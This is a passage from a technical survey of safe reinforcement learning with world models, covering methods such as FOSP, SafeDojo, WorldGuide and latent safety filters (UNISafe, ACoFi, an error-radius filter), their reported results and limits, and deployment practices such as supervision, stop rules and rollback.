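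Suppose the logs contain a bold action with Aʳ = 0.1 and Aᶜ = 0.1, and a careful one with Aʳ = −0.05 and Aᶜ = −0.1. In a state where u is 0.1, the bold action has a weight of 2.48 and the careful one 0.82. Where u is 0.9, the weights are 0.60 and 2.51, respectively. The policy therefore learns to favor the bold action where a violation is unlikely and the careful one where it is likely.

In states the cost critic rates as safe, FOSP requires the predicted future cost to stay at zero, and a penalty similar to SafeDreamer's grows when it doesn't. In other states, FOSP aims to reduce cost and return to safety. But the requirement applies to average cost, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still occasionally break the rule if high costs are rare.

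### How the offline policy guides the new one

When the agent starts to act, FOSP freezes the offline policy and creates a second policy that can keep learning. At every step, each policy proposes an action, and the critics give each proposal a score:

score = predicted reward / highest possible reward − predicted cost / highest possible cost

FOSP then picks one of the two at random, giving the higher-scoring one a greater chance. The resulting data go into the same buffer as the logs. The new policy learns from this mixture without having to stay close to the logged behaviour, and the old policy remains available as an alternative.

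The protection this gives depends on a temperature setting that controls the odds of picking each proposal. Cao and colleagues list it as 10. If rewards are never negative, scores range from −1 to 1, so under their formula even the largest possible gap, 2, gives the higher-scoring proposal only a 55% chance of being picked. If 10 is the inverse of the temperature, which would make more sense, a gap of just 0.2 gives it an 88% chance. In both cases, FOSP sometimes picks the lower-scoring proposal, and the critics that produce the scores may be wrong in unfamiliar states, so this is not a safety filter.

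### FOSP in simulation

Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using only camera images. Each task had 600 logged trajectories, a third each from a safe policy, an unsafe one and a random one. Training ran for a million steps offline, then another 500,000 with new data. They compared FOSP with SafeDreamer, DreamerV3, which does not account for safety, and Recovery RL, which switches to a recovery policy when it predicts danger. The table shows averages over the five tasks.

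| Method | Reward before own experience | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSP | 11.1 | 16.2 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| SafeDreamer | 6.7 | 12.5 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Recovery RL | 3.3 | 6.9 | 18.1 | 0.9 |
| DreamerV3 | 12.2 | 20.8 | 175.8 | 169.5 |

All three safety methods became much safer with their own experience, and FOSP also earned the most reward of the three. The logs helped too. After a million steps, a version of FOSP that learned only online had a lower reward and a higher cost in every task than the original had after 500,000.

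In one task, however, the cost rose before it fell. The offline policy for driving a simple robot to a goal had a cost of 1.5 per episode. The cost was 3.4 after 20,000 steps of new experience, 2.7 after 50,000, and 0.3 after 100,000. In the other four tasks, the cost had already fallen by 20,000 steps, but measurements at single points could miss a brief rise.

Cao and colleagues also varied the mixture of logs. With only safe trajectories, the world model learned to always predict zero cost, and the policy earned high rewards while often driving into hazards. With only unsafe trajectories, the agent became so cautious that it could hardly do the task. Adding random behaviour to either set reduced the corresponding problem. FOSP therefore needs logs that already contain harm, and the researchers recognise that this may be undesirable where safety is critical.

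### FOSP on a real robot arm

The physical test used a Franka robot arm that had to touch a target without hitting obstacles. A person controlled the arm remotely to record 200 trajectories, 50 of which included a collision. After offline training, the arm attempted three new versions of the task, one with differently shaped obstacles, one with a differently shaped target and one with more obstacles. It then made 40 updates from its own experience. Each result below comes from 20 trials.

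| New task | Success before, during and after updates | Collisions before, during and after updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 45%, 65% | 50%, 40%, 20% |
| 2 | 30%, 35%, 60% | 50%, 45%, 30% |
| 3 | 20%, 40%, 50% | 60%, 40%, 20% |

The arm improved quickly, but it collided in 25 of 60 trials during the updates and in 14 of 60 afterwards. These figures do not fit the paper's statement that FOSP can learn with "zero constraint violations". The logs gave the arm a useful start but did not prevent collisions. Cao and colleagues call the task preliminary and report that the results were unstable and sensitive to the learning rate.

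### Why simple fine-tuning often fails

The most direct approach is to train a world model on logs, discard the logs and continue training on the agent's own data. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* (Zhao, Scannell and colleagues, 2025) found that on many tasks this did not speed up learning. Its logs had no reward labels, varied in quality and came from several kinds of robot. Its world model has 280 million parameters and the same basic design as DreamerV3's.

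They looked closely at a task in which a robot arm has to put an object on a shelf. The agent's early data hardly overlapped with the logs, which caused three problems:

- The model was less accurate in the states the agent reached.
- The agent rarely got near the shelf, so continued training on its narrow data made the model forget what it had learned from the logs.
- Imagined rollouts start from states in the buffer. Since the new buffer contained few promising states, the policy could not practise the later parts of the task even in imagination.

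The second problem could also be serious for safety, because the model might forget what it learned from the logs about collisions, just as it can when records of old accidents drop out of a replay buffer.

Zhao and colleagues' first remedy is *experience rehearsal*. The logs are too large and varied to replay in full, so the agent retrieves only the logged trajectories whose first images are closest to those of its own episodes. It keeps training on these alongside its own data. This helps the model retain what it learned about relevant situations and gives imagined rollouts better starting points.

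The second remedy, *execution guidance*, uses a policy that imitates the retrieved trajectories. In some episodes, this policy takes over for a random stretch and brings the agent back to areas where the world model is more reliable. Zhao and colleagues show that such a mixture improves performance if the imitation policy is better than the new policy early in training. FOSP also mixes an old policy with a new one, but it chooses between them at every step using predicted reward and cost, whereas execution guidance follows a schedule that doesn't depend on cost.

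With both remedies, the agent scored nearly twice as high as DreamerV3 and another method that learned from scratch. The comparison covered 72 simulated tasks and six kinds of robot, with 150,000 samples for each agent, but it measured task performance and not safety costs. Keeping the agent near familiar states should make its predictions more reliable, but a state can be familiar because the logged robots often had accidents there. A version for safe learning would have to retrieve examples of harm for the cost predictor without letting the guiding policy imitate them.

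### Practising in a learned video model

Letting the policy practise in a world model before it acts can also reduce early accidents. *SafeDojo* (2026) does this for a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

The world model itself learns only from logs, although the practice may look like the agent's own experience. The logs contain 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of four tasks, half of them with collisions. SafeDojo uses these trajectories to fine-tune a general video generator with 14 billion parameters. The generator predicts the next eight frames from the current scene and the robot's next eight actions.

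A much smaller network, the safety head, receives the model's internal representation of the scene and the eight proposed actions, and predicts for each step the probability that the robot will touch an obstacle. The simulator provides the correct answers for training. A second network estimates from the predicted frames whether the task has succeeded.

The policy then tries 16 imagined trajectories from the same starting point and learns to favour those with more progress and less risk. A multiplier like SafeDreamer's applies a limit of 0.2 to the average risk. SafeDojo measures a trajectory's risk by averaging its 16 highest contact probabilities, because a short collision would barely change an average over all 240 steps of a typical rollout.

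Even so, very short collisions can stay below the limit. If the safety head assigns contact a probability of 1 at three steps and 0 at the rest, the risk is 3/16, or about 0.19. Meeting the limit therefore doesn't rule out contact, and one touch can knock over a glass. The paper also warns that meeting the limit in imagination does not show that the robot will meet a safety limit in use.

The researchers then tested the policies in the original simulator instead of the learned model. Training used obstacles near the target (Level I), while a second test placed them along the robot's path (Level II). In the table, a safe success is a task completed without contact. The collision figures also include failed attempts. SafeVLA learns under a cost limit without a world model, and AEGIS is a safety filter.

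| Method | Level I safe success | Level I collisions | Level II safe success | Level II collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 39.0% | 36.1% | 43.4% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS | 28.5% | 18.5% | 30.5% | 11.5% |
| SafeVLA | 45.0% | 28.8% | 49.5% | 24.1% |
| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.6% | 26.3% |

*SafeDojo* emphasises safe success, where its method is clearly ahead on Level I and matches SafeVLA on Level II. AEGIS was by far the best at avoiding collisions, but it completed only about a third of the tasks. SafeDojo still touched an obstacle in more than a quarter of episodes on both levels, though it needed far fewer accidents for training. One SafeVLA policy went through 4,282 unsafe trajectories, compared with 750 in SafeDojo's logs for the same group of tasks.

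For tests on physical robots, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and placed a box in the robot's path. In 50 trials across five tasks, SafeDojo completed 38, 35 of them without touching the box. SafeVLA completed 20, 18 of them safely. The results do not include collisions in the 12 trials that SafeDojo failed, so the total number of collisions is unknown. Still, the results suggest that simulated collisions can teach a model something useful about physical ones.

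### Failures from earlier versions of the policy

SafeDojo's collisions come from a fixed set of logs, but a policy also produces its own failures during training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use these failures to train a world model in *WorldGuide*. They save copies of a vision-language-action policy at intermediate points in its training, run them in a simulator and keep the failed episodes. Typical mistakes include narrowly missing an object or letting go too early. They add cruder failures by disturbing the robot's actions or moving objects, much as CureWM does.

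The method, WorldGuide, has three stages:

1. The world model learns to predict what follows from actions in both successful and failed episodes.
2. Another model watches each failure and marks when it begins. WorldGuide pairs that moment with a similar-looking moment from a success at the same task, then trains the world model to represent the two outcomes differently.
3. The policy trains with a reward for actions whose predicted outcome resembles a success. The world model is no longer needed once training ends.

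Pairing failures with successes seems to matter more than the failures themselves. On 12 simulated two-armed tasks in their standard setting, the basic policy succeeded 80.1% of the time. A world model trained only on successes raised this to 82.4%, adding failures raised it to 83.0%, and pairing them with successes raised it to 85.7%. When Liu and colleagues paired successes with random failures from the same task, the success rate was 78.3%, lower than with no world model.

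This may help explain why Xu and colleagues' model learned little from its policy's own failures, which had no such closely matched successes. However, WorldGuide's stage-by-stage results combine both kinds of failure, so they don't show how much the earlier policies contributed.

On a physical robot, WorldGuide succeeded in 11 of 60 trials, compared with 7 of 60 for each of two other policies. The difference is small, and all three policies often repeated a movement that had just failed. Liu and colleagues measured task success but not safety cost, so a missed grasp and a crushed hand would each count as one failure.

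### Language agents that try alternatives

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applies a similar idea to language agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as clicking a link or calling a program. Training starts from expert examples. At points along an expert's path, the agent proposes other actions, carries them out and records the resulting page or message. It learns from these results, so it does not need a reward.

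The agent can learn from these results in two ways. In the first, the language model is trained to predict what follows each action, so it becomes a simple world model as well as a policy. In the second, it compares the results of its own actions with those of the expert's, writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better, and is trained on that explanation. Across eight environments, both approaches generally worked better than imitating the expert alone, including on unfamiliar tasks.

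These gains are in task success and don't show that the agent is safer. An agent could complete more purchases while also sending private information to more of the wrong websites. Trying alternatives is harmless in a test environment that resets, but on a live system an alternative action might delete a file or place an order, so the agent often should not try the actions that would teach it most about harm.

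### What a deployment has to specify

In most of these experiments, the worst outcome was a low score or a toppled object. Outside a laboratory, someone has to decide in advance how the agent may collect its own data and what to do if learning makes the agent perform worse.

Each trial needs a named supervisor with the means and authority to stop it. If the supervisor has to brake for the Car, it must move slowly enough to give them time to react. The plan should also set a number of collisions or interventions after which all trials stop, so that nobody has to decide whether to stop while under pressure to finish the training run.

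Each intervention must be recorded with a cost. Otherwise the data will be as misleading as the supervised Car's logs in the PROCO example, and each successful rescue will make the next policy more dangerous. Someone should therefore check the new data before training, especially the cost labels around each stop. They should keep faulty sensor readings out of the buffer but leave real accidents in, even if those lower the average score.

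Even when new data has been accepted for training, the resulting policy should pass the same tests as the current one before it is used, along with replays of past accidents in a simulator if one is available. Small tests are weak evidence, though. If a policy has no collisions in 20 independent trials, its true collision rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence level would take about 300 trials without a collision.

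The more often a developer updates the policy, the more likely a weak test is to accept a worse one. Suppose the current policy collides in 10% of trials, and the developer accepts any new policy with at most 2 collisions in 20 trials. A policy with a true collision rate of 20% would pass about 21% of the time. If ten updates in a row each produced a policy that bad, at least one would pass about 90% of the time.

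Some harmful updates will therefore get through, so the developer needs a way to reverse them. A usable backup has to include the world model, the critics, the policy, the safety limits and a record of which data trained them, all from the same version. Saving only the old policy is not enough. FOSP, for example, freezes its offline policy but keeps updating the world model that supplies the policy's internal state, so the same camera image may later lead the frozen policy to a different action.

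The developer should also decide beforehand when to return to the previous version, for example after a serious collision or if the collision rate exceeds that version's. After restoring it, the developer should set aside the data collected since the update until someone has found the cause of the problem. If the cause was a wrong cost label, training on the same data would bring the problem back.

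## Acting in an environment the model has not seen

Restoring an old version undoes a bad update, but it doesn't help when the environment itself has changed, because every saved version learned from the environment as it was before. An environment can be unfamiliar in three ways:

- The agent reaches *new states under familiar dynamics*. For example, the hazards stand in a new arrangement, but the Car's wheels grip the floor as they always did.
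- The *dynamics change*. Someone polishes the floor, and the same action now moves the Car further.
- There are *hazards the model cannot represent*. The sensors may not detect a glass panel, or the camera may show a small block that the encoder leaves out of the internal state.

The two sources of data offer different things in each case:

| | Own experience | Another agent's logs |
|---|---|---|
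| New states | The agent can visit them and correct its model, at the risk of an accident | Cover whatever the other agent reached, which may include places the learner has never been |
| Changed dynamics | Shows the change from the first step after it, although the older data now describe the wrong floor | Help if the other agent met similar conditions, such as a driver who recorded a winter on icy roads |
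| Hazards the model cannot represent | Records the cost of an accident, but the internal state contains nothing that would predict the next one | Have the same gap, unless they include labels or sensor readings that reveal the hazard |

Neither the agent's own experience nor another agent's logs cover changes that happen after the data was collected. If someone polishes the floor this morning, a model trained yesterday on the Car's own driving is as wrong about the floor as one trained on logs. An agent that keeps learning can update its model later, but it has to use the old model when it first encounters the change. Researchers have therefore developed filters that check the model's predictions while the agent is acting.

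### The latent safety filter

A filter that checks only the next predicted state for a hazard may intervene too late, because the Car may already be going too fast to stop. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, addresses this by computing the states from which failure is unavoidable. The classical version needs exact equations of motion and a formula for what counts as failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces both with learned parts. Its *latent safety filter* works on a world model's internal state z, so it can guard against failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define with a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

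The filter needs a *failure margin*, l(z), which is positive in safe states and negative in failed ones. A small network learns it from observations that people or a simulator have labelled. The safety value of a state is then

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

This is the worst margin the agent will meet from now on if it acts as safely as it can. Suppose the Car can be in one of four states:

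- In the hazard, l is −1. The Car can drive straight out again, but V is still −1, because the minimum keeps the worst moment.
- At full speed 20 cm from the hazard, l is 1, but every action leads into the hazard. V is min{1, −1} = −1.
- Standing still at a safe distance, l is 2, and the Car can stay there. V is 2.
- Further back, l is 3. The Car can speed up towards the hazard (V = −1) or brake to a stop (V = 2). V is min{3, 2} = 2.

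The Car 20 cm away has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failing. Xue and colleagues call this an infeasible state. Under V, many safe steps cannot make up for one failure, whereas they can under a limit on average cost.

Nakamura and colleagues compute V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, using imagined rollouts of 25 steps in one of their simulations. They add a discount factor so that training settles on a single answer:

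V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

The same training produces a backup policy, which picks the action with the highest V(next z). The filter predicts the state the proposed action would lead to. If V of that state is above a threshold ε, the filter carries out the action. Otherwise, it switches to the backup action. In theory ε could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.3 or 0.4 for their robot arms to allow for numerical errors and delays.

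In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The task policy alone succeeded in 32 of 50 trials and toppled a block in 18. With the filter, it succeeded in 40 and toppled a block in 10. An alternative filter, which learned the probability of failure instead of the worst margin, was very sensitive to its threshold. At a strict setting, it still had 11 failures and left 35 trials unfinished.

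In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. On a physical arm, a poor policy often spilled about 85% of a bag of sweets. With the filter, it spilled less than 5%, if anything, in all but one run.

The filter depends on the world model. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data in which a simulated car only drove straight or turned left. The filter then classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid a collision only by turning right. This gap in the data made the filter too cautious, but other gaps make it too optimistic.

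### UNISafe: disagreement as a kind of failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model whose training data never showed a car entering one of two danger zones. When the model predicted the result of driving into that zone, its images showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A check of the predicted state alone would find nothing unusual, because similar states appear in the training data.

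Their filter, UNISafe, therefore checks the step that leads to the state. An ensemble predicts what the action will do, and the filter measures the members' disagreement, u, separately from the randomness they predict. The failure margin becomes

min{ l(z), κ(ε_u − u) }

where ε_u is an uncertainty threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. A step with too much disagreement counts as a failure even if the predicted state looks safe. This is close to MOReL's use of HALT during offline planning, but UNISafe also applies it while the robot is moving, and the filter turns back before unfamiliar ground becomes unavoidable.

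The developer sets ε_u using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns past errors into a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose the developer keeps 99 logged trajectories out of training. For each one, the developer finds the level of uncertainty that only 5% of its steps exceed, then sorts the 99 levels and takes the 90th smallest as ε_u. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance that no more than 5% of its steps will exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms on trajectories like those in the logs, but the developer has no examples of unfamiliar steps and so can't tell how many of them the filter will catch.

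Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe using total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

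UNISafe halved the failure rate of the unfiltered policy, but one attempt in five still failed. The version in the last row does not separate disagreement from randomness. It failed slightly less often, but it interrupted the robot so much that more than a quarter of its attempts ran out of time.

### ACoFi: a threshold that moves

UNISafe fixes its threshold before the robot starts. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust theirs during use. Their method, ACoFi (Adaptive Conformal Filtering), keeps the learned safety value as it is and looks for inconsistencies in it:

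1. Before a step, a network predicts the safety value of the proposed action, Q.
2. After the step, the filter recalculates that value from the new observation. The result is R.
3. If Q was higher than R, the prediction was too optimistic, and the filter stores the difference. Otherwise it stores zero.
4. The filter sets a margin q that most of the stored differences do not exceed. The next action has to clear the usual threshold by roughly this margin.

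The developer chooses a target miss rate α, where a miss is a step on which the difference exceeds the margin. The filter keeps its own working rate, αₜ, and uses the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the stored differences as its margin. After each step,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is a learning rate, not the multiplier or price of earlier methods. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, as in one of their experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and widens the margin, while any other step raises αₜ by 0.01. The two effects balance when one step in five is a miss.

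Huriot and colleagues tried ACoFi on a version of the Car's task with movable obstacles and only camera images. They averaged 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0.80 |

ACoFi greatly reduced the number of unsafe steps, although every filter kept the Car from reaching most of its goals. A step counts as unsafe here when the *learned* safety value is negative, not when there is a collision, so the filter was evaluated with the same network that guided it.

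### Comparing predictions with observations

A filter from September 2026 measures the world model's error directly. At each step, the model predicts the next internal state. When the new observation arrives, the encoder computes the internal state from it, and the distance between the two is the model's error. The filter turns recent errors into a radius q with the same kind of adaptive rule as ACoFi, and rates a proposed action by the worst state within that radius of the prediction:

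V̄ = min of V(z) over all z within distance q of the predicted state

Suppose V is 0.5 at the predicted state, and the filter accepts an action only if the lowest V within a radius of that state is above 0.15. If the radius is small and the lowest value is 0.3, the filter accepts the action. If larger errors widen the radius and the lowest value drops to −0.2, it rejects the same action. At the start of a run there are no errors on record, so the filter begins with its maximum radius, which comes from calibration data.

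The filter that searches for the worst state took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. That is still fast enough for a robot arm that acts 15 times per second and so has 67 milliseconds for each decision.

### A car on a slippery floor

This error-radius filter was compared with the others on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. The world model learned from 1,500 trajectories, none of which contained a slippery zone. The test then added a slippery zone that multiplied the car's speed by 1.5. If the model predicts that the car will move 10 cm per step, the car now moves 15 cm and reaches the obstacle in two thirds of the predicted time.

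The car entered the zone at step 10. UNISafe's measure of disagreement hardly changed and stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle. ACoFi's stored differences stayed at zero for several steps because the learned value implied that the car was getting safer, so its margin did not grow and the car crashed too. With the error-radius filter, the gap between predicted and observed states rose sharply when the car entered the zone, the radius grew, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

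UNISafe missed the change because an ensemble's members can all be wrong in the same way. If five models learn from the same 1,500 trajectories, which contain plenty of examples of the car's ordinary movement, all five predict 10 cm. Their disagreement is zero, even though each is wrong by 5 cm. Disagreement measures how firmly the old data determine a prediction, not whether those data still apply, so it is better suited to detecting new states than changed dynamics.

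ACoFi has a similar problem. It compares two outputs of a value function learned from the same outdated world model, and both can be wrong even when they are consistent.

An ensemble can also miss an obstacle that the world model has stopped tracking. In a driving simulator, *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* found that the model's predictions did not retain the obstacle's position. Ensemble disagreement scored 0.52 at detecting obstacles, about the same as guessing.

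A large prediction error is a more direct warning, but the agent cannot tell from the error alone what caused it. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026) uses a world model's surprise to discount readings from faulty sensors. This helps when a sensor is broken, but if the floor has changed, the surprising readings are evidence of the change, and an agent that discards them will keep relying on its old model.

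### Tests on robot arms

In another simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted attempts, 1,286 of which were failures. When the model made only its ordinary errors, the error-radius filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others.

The developers then made the model's time steps too long or too short, or gave it observations that were two or four steps old. Under these changes, the error-radius filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the original latent safety filter. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified ordinary states as unfamiliar, and the arm stalled. The error-radius filter also left more attempts unfinished than before, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption, but the vase stayed upright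 in those attempts.

A physical robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In each of three conditions, the developers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. They counted a failed recording as rescued if the filter's intervention prevented the failure.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | All four filters rescued a significant number of failures |
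| Sudden, forceful throw | The error-radius filter and UNISafe rescued many, ACoFi and the original filter hardly any |
| Observations 10 steps old | The best of the other filters rescued half as many as the error-radius filter |

The old observations looked normal, so the predictions of UNISafe's ensemble agreed even though the observations were two thirds of a second out of date. But replays favour UNISafe in another respect, because a recording continues whatever the filter does, so the stalling seen in the simulation could not occur.

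### What the guarantees cover

ACoFi and the error-radius filter both come with a proof about how often their margins are too small. For the error-radius filter with the simulated arm's settings, the proof shows that in at least 95% of runs, the true error exceeds the radius on at most 30% of the steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. With the physical arm's settings, the figures are 75% of runs and 45% of the steps.

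A 200-step run could therefore have 60 steps with too small a radius and still satisfy the 30% limit, though one such step may be enough for an accident. In the proof, every step counts equally, whether the robot is next to the vase or nowhere near it, and the steps with too small a radius can come in a row.

ACoFi's update rule shows how this could happen. Suppose α is 0.2, λ is 0.05, and the filter starts with αₜ = 0.2. For 200 steps, no prediction is too optimistic, so αₜ rises to 2.2. At any value above 1, the margin is zero. Then the floor changes, and every prediction is too optimistic. Each miss lowers αₜ by only 0.04, and the 200 zeros on record keep the quantile at zero for longer still. The margin first rises above zero after 50 misses, which at 15 steps per second takes more than three seconds. Yet 50 misses in 250 steps is exactly 20%, so the filter has met its target. (The error-radius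 filter is less prone to this, because its measured errors are almost never exactly zero.)

Even if the radius is large enough at a given step, V may be wrong or the backup policy may fail. The error-radius proof also assumes that deployment runs resemble the calibration runs. The filter can break this assumption by intervening if the calibration data contain no recoveries after an intervention. The filter's developers do not claim a formal guarantee of safety, and neither do Seo and colleagues for UNISafe.

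### Hazards missing from the internal state

None of these filters can react to a hazard that the encoder has dropped. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball to a goal. A block placed at random in the maze appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. Before each action, a filter estimates whether the ball would touch a wall or the block, and brakes instead if it would.

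They built the filter in three ways and calibrated each to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions:

| What the filter works from | Dangerous actions accepted | Those caused by the block | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's internal state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| The same, with safety labels added to the model's training | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

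The filter in the first row meets its overall target but still accepts more than one in seven of the actions that would hit the block. These errors have little effect on the average because most of the dangerous actions involved walls.

Mootz and colleagues also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The filter based on the world model's internal state treated both scenes the same in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter with the separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs.

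Losing the block also explains the unnecessary refusals. If the filter can't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one, it has to refuse both to block the dangerous one. Mootz and colleagues grouped similar internal states and actions into cells and measured the share of safe actions that were in the same cell as a dangerous one. This share was 96% to 97% for the world model's internal state, but 44% to 46% for the separate encoder. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least this share of the safe actions to catch every dangerous one in the data. Their trained filters refused far fewer because they could make finer distinctions within a cell.

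Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. The filter with the separate encoder reduced these rates to 6% and 1%, and the planner still reached 72% of the reachable goals. With the filter based on the world model's internal state, the planner reached only 39%.

Training the world model itself to predict cost, as SafeDreamer does, may not solve the problem, because the similar step in the second row helped little. That result comes from one maze and one world model, so other models may respond better. A separate encoder can only recover what the sensors recorded, so if the block were transparent, all three filters would miss it.

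A model can also represent an object correctly but leave out the harm it causes. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) tested video world models on dangerous actions drawn from incident reports and safety manuals. The models often played down or omitted the warning signs and the severe outcomes. A filter that checks predictions for harm will miss any harm the model leaves out.

### Whether adapting well requires a causal model

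The slippery floor raises the general question of what an agent must know to cope with changes it has never met. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that adapts well enough to a large set of changes must have learned an approximate *causal model* of its environment. Such a model shows what would happen if someone changed one part of the environment, not only which things usually occur together.

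Suppose that in the Car's logs, the floor is dark when wet, and drivers brake early on dark floors. A model of correlations could learn that dark floors go with early braking, while a causal model would include the links from water to grip and from grip to stopping distance. If someone lays a dark carpet or spills water on a pale floor, only the causal model gives the right prediction.

The theorem measures adaptation by *regret*, the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance after the change. The smaller the regret, the closer the agent's causal model must be to the true one, and an agent with no regret must have learned the true model exactly. The proof shows that an observer who knows how the agent's decisions vary from one change to the next can recover the causal model from those decisions. Richens and Everitt demonstrated this on synthetic data.

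The result has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must do well across a very large set of changes, which includes interventions on each relevant part of the environment and mixtures of them.
- The changes must matter, in that different conditions call for different decisions.
- The agent's decision must not alter the parts of the environment that determine its reward. Diagnosing a patient fits this description. Driving does not, because each action changes where the Car is next.

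The theorem therefore does not apply directly to most of the agents described so far. It also provides no method for learning a causal model, and good results in a few familiar tests are no evidence that an agent has one. The theorem is still useful for thinking about data. In the drug example, confounding made it impossible to identify the drug's true effect from the logs. An agent trained only on such logs, with no further assumptions, could not be relied on to adapt when doctors changed how they chose patients.

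### Where runtime checks run out

A filter can measure a prediction error only after the step that caused it. Suppose the Car needs 30 cm to brake on the normal floor and 60 cm on the polished floor, and its filter starts braking 35 cm from a hazard. If the Car first touches the polished area 35 cm from a hazard, even a filter that detects the change at once is too late, because the remaining distance allows only 35/60 of the braking the Car needs. The Car would have had to do the rest on the normal floor, starting at least 12.5 cm before the polished area, when there was no error to measure yet. It could have avoided the collision only with a prior reason to expect a slippery floor, such as a weather report, or with a speed limit set for the worst surface.

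Comparing predictions with observations also fails to reveal a hazard that both omit. For example, when the Car drives toward a clean glass door, the model predicts an open corridor and the camera shows one, so the prediction error stays near zero until the Car hits the glass.

The filters based on reachability learn their backup action from the same world model whose errors they are meant to guard against. Huriot and colleagues say that ACoFi only decides when to switch to its backup and does not certify the backup as safe. The guarantee from Mootz and colleagues requires that braking always brings the ball to a safe stop. They checked 2,500 simulated stops and found no later contact, but a slippery floor makes braking unreliable. UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances. If the robot can reach only unfamiliar states, no action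 leads to one that the filter accepts.

The backup therefore needs its own tests in the conditions where the filter is most likely to trigger it, such as wet floors, worn tyres and delayed camera images. Where stopping is dangerous, as on a motorway, someone has to provide a different backup before the agent is allowed to drive there.
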